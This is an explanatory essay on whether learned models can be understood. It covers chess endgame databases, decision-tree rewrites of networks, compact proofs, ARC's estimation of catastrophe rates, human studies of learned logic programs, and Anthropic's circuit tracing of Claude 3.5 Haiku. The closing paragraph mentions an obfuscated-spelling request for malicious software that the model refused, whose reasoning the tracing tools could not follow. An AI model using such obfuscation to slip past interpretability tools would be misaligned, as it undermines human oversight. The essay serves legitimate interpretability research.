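A chess endgame database shows how widely the claims can differ. It lists every possible position with a small number of pieces and gives the result of each with perfect play. A program builds it backwards, marking all the checkmates, then the positions from which a player can reach one in a single move, then the positions in which every move by the other side leads to one already marked as lost, and so on until nothing changes. To play, a computer looks up the positions it can reach and picks the best.

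A table of chess positions with only two kings and one pawn has $48 \times 64 \times 64 \times 2 = 393{,}216$ entries, including some illegal positions, because the pawn can be on 48 squares, each king can be on 64, and either side can be next to move. Databases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, which number in the hundreds of trillions. Some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves.

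Anyone can inspect every entry in the table, and using it takes no skill. Nobody could memorize the table, but a person could remember the rules of chess and the method of working backwards, and rebuild it given unlimited paper. If that procedure counts as the algorithm, the table passes Barnett's test. It also does very well on Kt complexity, because the procedure is short and even $2^{60}$ steps would add only 60 to its length.

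But the table contains no reasons, though people have found their own for some positions. If a pawn is running to the far end of the board without help from its king, a player can imagine a square whose side is the distance the pawn still has to go. If the opposing king can step into that square, it will catch the pawn. This rule, which appears nowhere in the table, settles a large number of entries at a glance. Nobody has found a comparable rule for many of the longest wins with seven pieces. Yet the larger table is more compressible, because it has vastly more entries and the recipe for it is hardly longer. So compressibility can increase while human understanding decreases.

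People can learn from such a database, but it takes work. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, with a computer using a database to defend. Perfect play would have won in about 30 moves, but Browne failed to win in the 50 he was allowed. He studied the ending for a week, tried again from a similar position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, which was still slower than perfect play.

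Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. An endgame database gives perfect answers without containing any such explanation, so good answers alone don't establish their claim. A chatbot's network does differ from a database in a way that supports the claim, because it can't store a reply to every possible message and must build its replies from parts it reuses. Researchers still have to examine those parts to find out whether people can understand them.

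### The same network written as a tree

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* proves that any given ReLU network can be matched exactly by a decision tree, so someone who insists on a tree because trees are readable can have one. The three-unit loan network is small enough to show how.

The tree branches on whether each unit in turn is on or off (outputting zero), and each path ends in a formula for the score. Three units allow $2^3 = 8$ patterns of on and off, but unit B can't be on while unit A is off, so only six are possible.

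| Income | Guarantor | Units on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | No | None | 0 |
| Under 30,000 | Yes | C | 1 |
| Exactly 30,000 | No | A | 1 |
| Exactly 30,000 | Yes | A, C | 2 |
| Over 30,000 | No | A, B | 1 |
| Over 30,000 | Yes | A, B, C | 2 |

The original loan tree had three leaves and this one has six. It gives incomes of exactly 30,000 a separate branch, which has no meaning for a lender and exists only because of how the network builds its switch. A person can repair the tree by noticing that the last four rows all lead to a loan, and this observation, rather than the change of form, makes the rule clear.

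With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ patterns. Twenty units allow up to 1,048,576, as many as there are leaves in a full tree of depth 20. The real number may be far smaller. For a single layer of $n$ units reading $d$ numbers, it is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k} \quad \text{when } d \le n,$$

which for 20 units and two inputs comes to $1 + 20 + 190 = 211$. With 20 inputs or more, all 1,048,576 patterns are possible.

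The lender's larger network might have a layer of 250 units, each taking all 200 facts as input, which accounts for its 50,000 weights. There are then at most $2^{250}$ patterns, which is more than $10^{75}$. Most would never occur, but the tree would still be too large to print.

Following even a single path through this tree wouldn't help Marta understand the network, although the tree is perfectly faithful to it. A question in the loan tree was about her income, but a question in this one would be whether a weighted sum of 200 facts about her is greater than zero, and her path could contain 250 such questions. Answering them all takes 50,000 multiplications, as many as running the network. She could still inspect every step and do the calculations by hand in the same 14 hours, but she would be no better at memorizing the tree or predicting its answers than she was with the network.

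### The length of a proof

The difference between running a model and understanding it can be measured by comparing the lengths of proofs about the model. For example, the three-unit network grants a loan to everyone who earns at least 30,000. One way to prove this for whole-number incomes up to 100,000 is to run all 140,002 cases, with and without a guarantor. Another is to show that at incomes of 30,000 or more, the outputs of units A and B always differ by 1 and unit C never subtracts anything, so the score is at least 1. The second proof takes only two lines and has no upper limit on income, but writing it requires having noticed the switch.

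Gross, Agrawal and colleagues apply this idea to trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to pick out the largest number in a list. They then looked for proofs that a network's accuracy was at least a certain figure, and measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. The longest kind of proof runs the network on every possible list, which takes 16,777,216 runs for lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A shorter proof covers many lists at once by using knowledge of how the network works, for example that it gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the one with the most weight.

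"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 proof strategies and tests them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a stronger guarantee of performance. The main obstacle was that a real network contains many small errors with no pattern. A proof that can't describe these errors briefly must allow for the worst case of each, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is of little use.

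This comes closer than Kt complexity to what de Regt had in mind, because a short proof shows what a model will do without running it on every input. But it still doesn't measure what people grasp. Computers checked these proofs, and a computer could presumably find a short proof that no human can follow. The networks were also tiny, and the task had one correct answer that everybody knew beforehand.

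The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a weaker standard than proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe. The obvious method is sampling: running the model on many random inputs and counting the failures. But if a model fails once in a million cases, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no failures. A mechanistic estimator works from the model's structure instead. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture.

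ARC reports that its estimators often do far better than sampling on the quantities it has studied. But the principle is about random instances, and a trained network is not random. An estimator of this kind would also give its users a number without an explanation. For example, a lender could learn that its network wrongly refuses three in every thousand applicants without learning which applicants these are or why they were refused.

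## Is a program learned from data understood once it can be read?

An algorithm that learns a program outputs rules, which at least look readable. Cropper and Dumančić say that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. Since the 1980s, researchers have questioned how easy such programs are to read, and a few have given learned programs to people and measured what they could do after reading them.

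### What a learner should be able to teach

Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, proposed in 1988 to judge learning programs by more than their accuracy. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) set out his three criteria in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches those rules to a person, who then does better than if she had studied the data alone.

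In Michie's terms, a network that forecasts repayment better as the lender's file grows is a weak learner. The algorithm that built the loan tree is a strong one, because it produces questions in words. To find out whether it is ultra-strong, the lender could give some loan officers the eight past loans and others the tree, then ask both groups to predict whether new applicants will repay. The officers with the tree might do no better, since a sharp officer could find such a simple rule herself. A clear rule can therefore fail the ultra-strong test if its readers don't need it.

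Michie also had a name for the range of procedures that people can use, the "human window". *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) begins with a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977. It played the chess ending of queen against rook, the one Walter Browne struggled to win, by looking up moves in a table of four million positions. A program given only the rules of chess would have to look ahead instead of using a table. If each side has 30 moves to make and only two sensible choices each time, there are $2^{60}$ lines of play, or about a billion billion.

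Nobody can memorize the table or carry out the search. The human window lies between them, where a procedure is short enough to remember and quick enough to use. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino likewise connect the window with the trade-off between time and space in chess endings.

### Chess trees that experts couldn't follow

A procedure written in symbols can still be too complex for people to understand. Around 1980, researchers used ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that builds decision trees from examples, to learn chess endings. Michie (1982) describes tests on the ending of rook against knight, using patterns that chess masters recognize easily but that were effectively impossible to program by hand. The researchers chose which facts about the board to use so that each question in a tree meant something to a chess player. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory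 Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts still had trouble understanding the trees because they were so complex. The Chess Programming Wiki's article *Alen Shapiro* describes the rules that ID3 produced as "massively unwieldy and incomprehensible".

Michie's student Alen Shapiro worked on a remedy. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), a chess expert first divides the problem into smaller ones. ID3 then learns a small tree for each part from the expert's examples, and a tree at the top combines the answers.

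In one of Shapiro's endings, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and White moves next. Shapiro divided the question of whether White can win into nine parts, each small enough to need fewer than seven facts about the board. Several parts match ideas players already have, such as a double attack, in which one move makes two threats. In the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, one part is whether the pawn can reach the far end of the board unaided, which players judge using an imaginary square around the pawn.

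The structured rules classified the positions correctly, including some that players at international master level would find difficult. Shapiro also trained 50 trees on the pawn-against-rook ending without dividing it up, and these were 100% correct too. So accuracy alone didn't distinguish the two kinds of rule.

This improvement depended on an expert who could say how to divide the problem. It also rested on the judgement of Shapiro and his experts that the rules were understandable, since Muggleton and colleagues found no documented attempt to apply Michie's ultra-strong criterion before their own. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines rebuilt Shapiro's solution more compactly, and says that both trees and rules are generally difficult to understand on substantial problems.

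Some induced rules were easier to understand. Shapiro describes Michalski's work on soybean diseases, in which a program learned diagnostic rules from examples. These rules were more accurate than those engineers had obtained by interviewing plant experts, and the experts could check them in their heads. Soybean diagnosis was a simpler problem than the chess endings, so the rules had less to cover.

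### The same rule with and without its names

Muggleton and colleagues tested readers on small programs about family relations. With ordinary names throughout, one of them looks like this, where the comma means "and":

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y. A parent is a father or a mother. If Jake is John's father and John is Harry's father, then Jake is Harry's grandparent.

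A learning algorithm may introduce a helper term like "parent" by itself, which researchers call predicate invention, but it doesn't know the English word. If the data also use codes for "father" and "mother", the program becomes:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- q1(X,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- q2(X,Y).
```

Given the facts `q1(ab,cd)` and `q1(cd,ef)`, a careful reader can still work out that `p(ab,ef)` is true in the same number of steps. But what she knows about families no longer helps her. If the last line were missing, she would see at once that the program with names left out mothers, but the coded program would look complete. She also can't tell what the program is about. If `q1` meant that a bus runs from X to Y and `q2` meant that a train does, `p` would find journeys with one change.

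The helper term makes the program shorter. Without it, the program has to list every combination of fathers and mothers, which takes four lines for grandparents and eight for great-grandparents, and the number doubles with each further generation. The helper term reduces this to one extra condition in the first line for each further generation.

### Whether readers could use the rules

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the language of these programs. Each student saw four programs and answered seven questions about each, such as whether one person stood in relation p to another. Some students saw "father", "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw codes in their place. The main term in each program was p for everyone, and the students had to say what they thought it meant.

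| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining students gave no name. The ancestor program was the hardest, probably because its definition refers to itself: an ancestor of Y is either a parent of Y or a parent of one of Y's ancestors.

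Students who named a program correctly got more answers right. Recognizing a familiar idea may have saved them from working through the rules, or the students who were good at working through the rules may also have found the names more easily. The researchers acknowledge this. They also found that asking students for a name before the questions didn't improve their answers, which is some evidence against the idea that naming a program helps students answer questions about it.

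According to the paper, familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Helper terms didn't help overall. They may have helped with the great-grandparent program when students saw codes and named the program last, but the evidence was weak. If helper terms had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time ($p = 0.09$).

Most students scored well above chance, so they could read these programs. But fewer than half recognized the grandfather or ancestor relation, even though they had studied the language. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had stronger programming backgrounds, answered every question correctly. How easily people read logic programs depends on their training.

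The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent rule as a rule of made-up chemistry and tested 43 more students who knew Prolog. They asked 22 of them to find the rule from examples. Thirteen tried to write it down, and only one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. Then they read the rule that a learning program called Metagol had found, and their average rose to 5.24. Another 21 students did an unrelated task before reading the rule and averaged 4.33, which was too close to 5.24 to rule out chance.

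So students learned something from the rule that almost none of them had found in the examples. But some of the gain may have come from a greater willingness to answer. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, so a student who guessed on those alone would average 2.5 right. The earlier average of 1.76 suggests that many students answered "don't know" or gave up.

The chemistry was also imaginary, so students could do well knowing only the rules in front of them. This makes it a good test of whether people can apply a rule they couldn't have found, but it can't show whether they would notice that a rule about real chemicals was wrong.

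### When a correct explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues found that a learned rule can also reduce people's performance. They taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A learning program called MIPlain had found a winning strategy for the player who goes first. The strategy depends on counting "pairs", lines where a player holds two of the three places and the third is free.

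| Position | What the learned rule tells the player |
|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Make the move that wins |
| Winnable in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none |
| Winnable in three moves | Make a move that gives you one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it you can win in two |

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine and then chose moves in 15 more. All of them learned what a pair was and saw the correct answers during training. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures that applied the learned rules to each training position. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. The researchers left out people whose first scores were unusually high or low.

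On positions winnable in two moves, the group with explanations did better afterwards than the group without them ($p = 0.028$). On positions winnable in one move, the explanations made no difference. On positions winnable in three moves, the groups started at the same level, but the group with explanations got worse ($p = 0.005$).

To account for this, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" that limits both a program's length and the work of using it. They measure length by the number of programs a learner might have to search through. With $m$ rule templates, $p$ basic terms and at most $j$ conditions per rule, the number of possible programs with $n$ rules is

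$$m^n \, p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In this game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so there are $32^n$ possible programs with $n$ rules. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could cope with two rules and a group of students with four. There are about a thousand possible programs with two rules and about a million with four. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out in full, and there are about 34 billion possible programs of that length.

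To measure the work of using a program $P$ to answer a question $q$, they add up the symbols in everything the program evaluates along the way:

$$\mathrm{Cog}(P,q) = \sum_{t \in S(P,q)} C(t).$$

Here $S(P,q)$ contains the items that the program evaluates, and $C(t)$ is the cost of item $t$, which for most items is its number of symbols. Finding one legal move in noughts and crosses has a total cost of 34, made up of 12 for the question, 21 for the same statement with the new board filled in, and 1 for the answer "true".

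An explanation can help only if using it takes less work than solving the problem from the rules of the game alone. The two-move rule meets this condition because the player counts pairs instead of looking ahead. An earlier program, MIGO, learned a rule that doesn't use pairs. Under that rule, the player looks for a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor stop the player from winning next turn. MIGO's rule is just as correct, but the player has to imagine the opponent's replies one by one. The one-move rule saves no work, since anyone who knows what counts as a win can already look for a winning move.

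This account is plausible but needs a new test. The researchers estimated the length limits from the same results the limits are supposed to explain. The three-move positions had a longer rule but were also harder. The formula for length counts the programs people would have to search to find the rule themselves, but the experimenters had given them the rule.

The comparison of university students showed no clear effect, but only nine students remained in it, two of whom had received no explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either. The researchers think that many adults already played too well to improve, and that the school pupils were overwhelmed.

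Some successful players could explain little in their written descriptions. Among people in the online groups who had seen the explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of a two-move strategy were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 among those who hadn't. Nobody gave a high-quality description of a three-move strategy. People can evidently get better at a task from a readable rule without being able to explain afterwards how it works.

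People may still be able to learn a long rule in parts. Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood some tasks better if they learned another task first. They also found that explaining an earlier task could improve understanding of a later one. This fits Shapiro's experience with chess, where players could follow a complicated rule when it was made up of smaller rules they understood.

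### What the labels contribute

In the 2022 blog post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that models based on logic, probability or cause and effect look easier to interpret than neural networks because people have labelled their parts. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery.

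The mathematics doesn't depend on the diagram's labels. The same diagram could show that the season affects room temperature and exercise, that both affect sleep, and that sleep affects how much someone gets done the next day. If the labels were random strings, it would look much less interpretable. Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts with things in the world. He thinks people are no better at checking these connections in a logical model than in a network, for example whether a part labelled "tree" really corresponds to trees. He suggests that a network's lack of labels may even be lucky, because it makes people's ignorance obvious.

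The one-line loan program shows how a label can go wrong. Suppose the lender's new application form asks for monthly instead of annual income, and nobody changes the program. An applicant who earns 41,000 a year enters about 3,400 and is refused unless she has a guarantor. Anyone can still read the line and predict what it will do with any number, but rereading it won't reveal that "income" now means monthly income.

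Several people replied to Wentworth that following a model's steps is different from knowing what its symbols refer to, and that logical models clearly make the steps easier to follow. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, said that being able to trace a decision back through a tree is already a victory, at least compared with neural networks. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough for a tree that imitated GPT-3, because people could trace any one decision but would struggle to predict its behavior in new circumstances without running it.

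Others objected that labels often come with the data. The lender's staff had labelled a column "income" before any algorithm was run on the file. Only the concepts the algorithm creates lack names, and a reader who knows what "father" and "mother" mean can work out what p1 means. This is a good reply for loan applications and medical records, but it is much weaker for photographs, where the inputs are the colours of individual pixels and the model creates almost every concept of interest.

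Wentworth and a commenter disagreed about whether a hypothetical tree detector, written by a programmer to look for green pixels, is interpretable. The commenter said it is, because a reader can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth said it isn't, because it doesn't reliably track trees. They agree about what the detector does, and the reader who predicts the failure has done what Wentworth wants: she has discovered that the label "tree" is wrong. She could do this because she could follow the detector's steps. Readable steps can't guarantee that a label is right, but they make some wrong labels much easier to find.

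Steven Byrnes agrees with Wentworth's main point but thinks his title is too strong. If a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled numbers to solve with a neural network and 5 with a probabilistic program, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If another problem takes a quadrillion numbers with the network and a trillion with the program, the program is still a thousand times smaller, but presumably nobody could interpret either. Having fewer parts therefore helps only if people can deal with the number that remains. The results of Ai and colleagues suggest that this number may have to be very small for a newcomer who has only an hour.

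### Large programs that people wrote

A researcher in probabilistic programming, where programs describe how data might have arisen by chance, was more hopeful about size. He or she pointed to three large pieces of software:

- Unity, an engine for video games, which models the physical world
- RenderMan, the program with which the film studio Pixar turns descriptions of scenes into images
- GLEAMviz, a simulator of epidemics

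Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but they are useful, and the researcher considers them far more interpretable than neural networks trained on data.

Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion from large programs written by people. He says that they are uninterpretable too, because their variables drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. The lender's "income" would be an example. He adds that the problem is much worse in a computer-generated program of the same size. A commenter replied that, if so, Wentworth had given up his claim that networks are no harder to interpret than the alternatives. Wentworth answered that networks must be compared with models that can do the same things. He said that a logical model that could do what a large network does would also have to be generated automatically, because nobody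 could write it by hand.

That answer shows a weakness in the comparison with game engines. Somebody decided what each part of Unity was for, so an engineer who has never seen a certain part can look up its purpose or ask a colleague, then test whether it does its job. Large software shows that people can work with a program none of them fully knows if they divided it into parts with known purposes, but not that they could use a program of the same size found by an algorithm. The researcher who gave the examples accepts that program synthesis is still at an early stage in building such models.

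In existing work, researchers often supply the purposes in advance. In 2015, Lake and colleagues built a system that represents handwritten characters as small programs, and they designed the set of possible programs so that people could understand their structure. Byrnes accepts that this works for handwriting, but he worries about a model of the whole world that might be a billion times more complicated, with parts for everything from the colour of tyres to tricks for solving mathematical problems.

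### Whether the difficulty comes from the network or the subject

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post by a writer known as 1a3orn, gives a reason to expect that any such model would be hard to read. Neural networks keep their weights in matrices, large blocks of numbers that critics often call inscrutable. The post argues that the difficulty comes mainly from what a network learns about. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so a model that predicts their text well has to represent an enormous amount. 1a3orn considers it obvious that no other type of learned model would be simpler if it predicted text as well as GPT-4 does.

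1a3orn also thinks matrices are fairly convenient to study, because researchers can copy the numbers and the calculations run in a fixed order. In a system more like a brain, units would fire at different times, and even measuring the strength of one connection might be a huge task.

Some evidence from chess supports this view. Shapiro cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns. The largest hand-built rule sets at the time contained little more than 2,000 rules. One pattern may not equal one rule, but a program that captured all that knowledge would probably be long in any form.

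Shapiro's own results suggest that the subject alone doesn't decide how hard a model is to read. His divided and undivided rules covered the same chess ending and were equally accurate, but he set out to replace the undivided rules because people couldn't follow them. 1a3orn could fairly reply that a chess expert divided the problem, and that nobody knows how to do this for everything people write about. The subject may set the minimum a reader has to learn, while the form of the model determines how much harder than that the job becomes.

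Modularity matters for the same reason. A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished modular systems, in which each part is trained for a job that people have defined, from systems trained as a whole to get the best final result. In a modular system, the part labelled "sprinkler" might report whether the valve is open. A network trained as a whole could learn to disregard the valve reading when other evidence suggests that the sensor is broken. That could improve its predictions, but "sprinkler" would no longer describe what the part does, and engineers might find it hard to say when the network uses the valve reading. Modular systems may therefore be easier to check but less accurate on the same problem.

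Experience with real networks raises another difficulty for 1a3orn. If complexity came only from the subject, researchers should find it easy to recover a simple rule from a network. But when Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues hid four-question trees, such as one about cars, in language models, predictions based on their best tool were not much better than guesses. In fairness to 1a3orn, the researchers put these simple rules into models that were already complicated, having learned a great deal from ordinary text.

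1a3orn compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, shortly before Kepler used them to discover his laws. The comparison is a good argument against giving up. But planets follow a few short laws, and nobody knows whether the contents of a language model can be described as briefly.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than the posts do. Researchers would take a network and a learned program that deal with the same subject and are equally accurate, and give each to comparable readers for the same amount of time, once with labels and once without. The readers would then predict the model's answers to new cases, look for a planted mistake, and try to correct it without changing anything else.

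If Wentworth is right, removing the program's labels should remove most of its advantage, at least when the two models are of similar size. If structure matters in its own right, readers of the unlabelled program should still do better. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with richer subjects. If 1a3orn is right, the program's advantage should shrink as both models grow, until readers can do little with either. Building the pair of models would be hard for a subject as broad as ordinary language, because no one has a learned program of the traditional kind that predicts text as well as a large network.

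### Names and explanations from language models

Language models might help supply the missing labels. The probabilistic-programming researcher said people had begun using them to make deliberately obscure code readable, and expected the same methods to work on learned programs. Given the coded family program and its data, a language model might suggest "parent" for p1. A reader could then once again use what she knows about families, and would notice if the line about mothers was missing.

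A wrong name could do more harm than a code like p1. Suppose the language model suggests "guardian" for p1. The name would fit the facts in most families, but an orphan's guardian is neither her father nor her mother, so a reader who relied on the name would make mistakes in cases like hers. The reader could catch the error by testing the name on an orphan, but with thousands of invented terms, she would have to decide which names to test. Byrnes also doubts that every useful term has an English name. He asks how anyone would label the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses when he thinks about mathematics.

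Language models can also describe a program in ordinary sentences. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that their explanations may be persuasive without accurately showing what their conclusions are based on. It recommends Michie's ultra-strong criterion as a safeguard, because researchers can test whether people can use what they are told.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations generated by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Other tasks and better explanations might give a different result. Each is worth testing, because the explanations in the Island Game were correct and still made some players worse.

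The same caution applies when a language model writes a whole program. The model normally supplies sensible names and comments, so the code may look as if a careful colleague wrote it. An engineer at the lender could read all of it and still need to check whether `income` is monthly or yearly.

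## How much of a large neural network can experts understand today?

Unlike a variable such as `income`, the units of a neural network don't come with names that an engineer can check. Finding good names for them is hard even for full-time researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks. So far, they can follow part of how a commercial language model reaches some of its answers. They can also explain a few simple behaviours almost completely in small networks trained to be readable.

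### Why reading the weights isn't enough

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to understand. Researchers think this happens partly because a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many units in a pattern. They call this superposition. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Batson says that some units are somewhat specific to one subject, such as legal questions or the tennis player Serena Williams, but that combinations of units seem to matter more.

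Two units are enough to hold three concepts, if the units can take negative values:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1 | 0 |
| Mortgages | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Guitars | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later ReLU unit that takes only unit 1 as input outputs 1 for asthma and 0 for the other two concepts. Another, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5u_1 + 0.87u_2)$, outputs about 1 for mortgages and 0 for the others. If a text mentions both asthma and mortgages, the values of units 1 and 2 add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both later units output only about 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

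An engineer who watched unit 1 would see it change for all three topics and might conclude that it had no clear meaning. The weights make sense only to someone who already knows the three patterns, and the file doesn't list them. A language model may have millions of patterns to find.

### Finding the parts and naming them

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's addition example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to other behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

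The researchers first look for candidate parts, which they call features. A language model has layers that process information at each token and attention layers that move information between tokens. The researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the processing layers while using only a few features at a time. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

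The first sum measures how far the transcoder's imitation $\hat{y}$ is from the real output $y$ at each layer $\ell$. The second is a penalty for using features, where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $W_i$ contains its outgoing weights. The tanh function rises and then levels off near 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$.

Their largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its outputs still differ noticeably from those of the layers it imitates, with a normalized error of 21.7%. The transcoder is therefore part of a surrogate model, though one that imitates the network layer by layer rather than copying only its final outputs. When the researchers replaced the processing layers of a smaller 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the model's top prediction for the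 next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, researchers correct the surrogate by adding what it misses as "error nodes" and copying the real model's attention patterns. The corrected surrogate gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

People then have to name the features by reading text in which each one is active and looking at which words it makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels suggested by software, but generally found human labels more reliable.

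Human labels can be wrong too. In the addition study, the researchers thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed, but it actually represented adding a 6 and a 9. They found such mistakes by plotting each feature's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can do this for a feature that seems to represent, for example, a reason for refusing a request, because there is no complete list of requests to test.

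### Tracing the steps and testing them

Next, software calculates how much each feature contributes to the others. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and a weight of $w_{s\to t}$ to feature $t$, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions. These form a diagram called an attribution graph, which can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Software removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain.

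At this stage, people group features that seem to do the same job. For example, when the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

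For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The graph describes the surrogate, so the researchers have to check it by changing the features' activity in the real model.

When researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found by asking the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state is a real intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain the new answer.

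The tests leave room for judgement because the researchers decide how strongly to change a feature and in which layers, and they usually report the layers where the change had the largest effect. They often change a whole group of features at once and check only whether the result moves in the expected direction. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to change their explanation to fit the results. They also admit that the setup guarantees some of the agreement inside the network, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

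Broader checks had mixed results. In the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The surrogate and the real model responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

The method can also prove researchers wrong, which is reassuring. Batson expected Claude to write rhyming poems one word at a time, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", but the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before that line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the second line, the model wrote a different one ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in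 only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may have missed some plans.

### How often circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provided satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one researcher about a year and a half of full-time work. If the success rate stayed the same, about 750 of those prompts would not yield satisfying insight.

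Some failures occur because the original method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In a story about Aunt Sally, the model correctly continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". When the model chooses the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph shows a feature that marks the right option, but not how the model identified it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

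Unusual text can also make a model's reasoning hard to trace. When someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask the model for malicious software, it refused. The graph contained almost nothing but error nodes for the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

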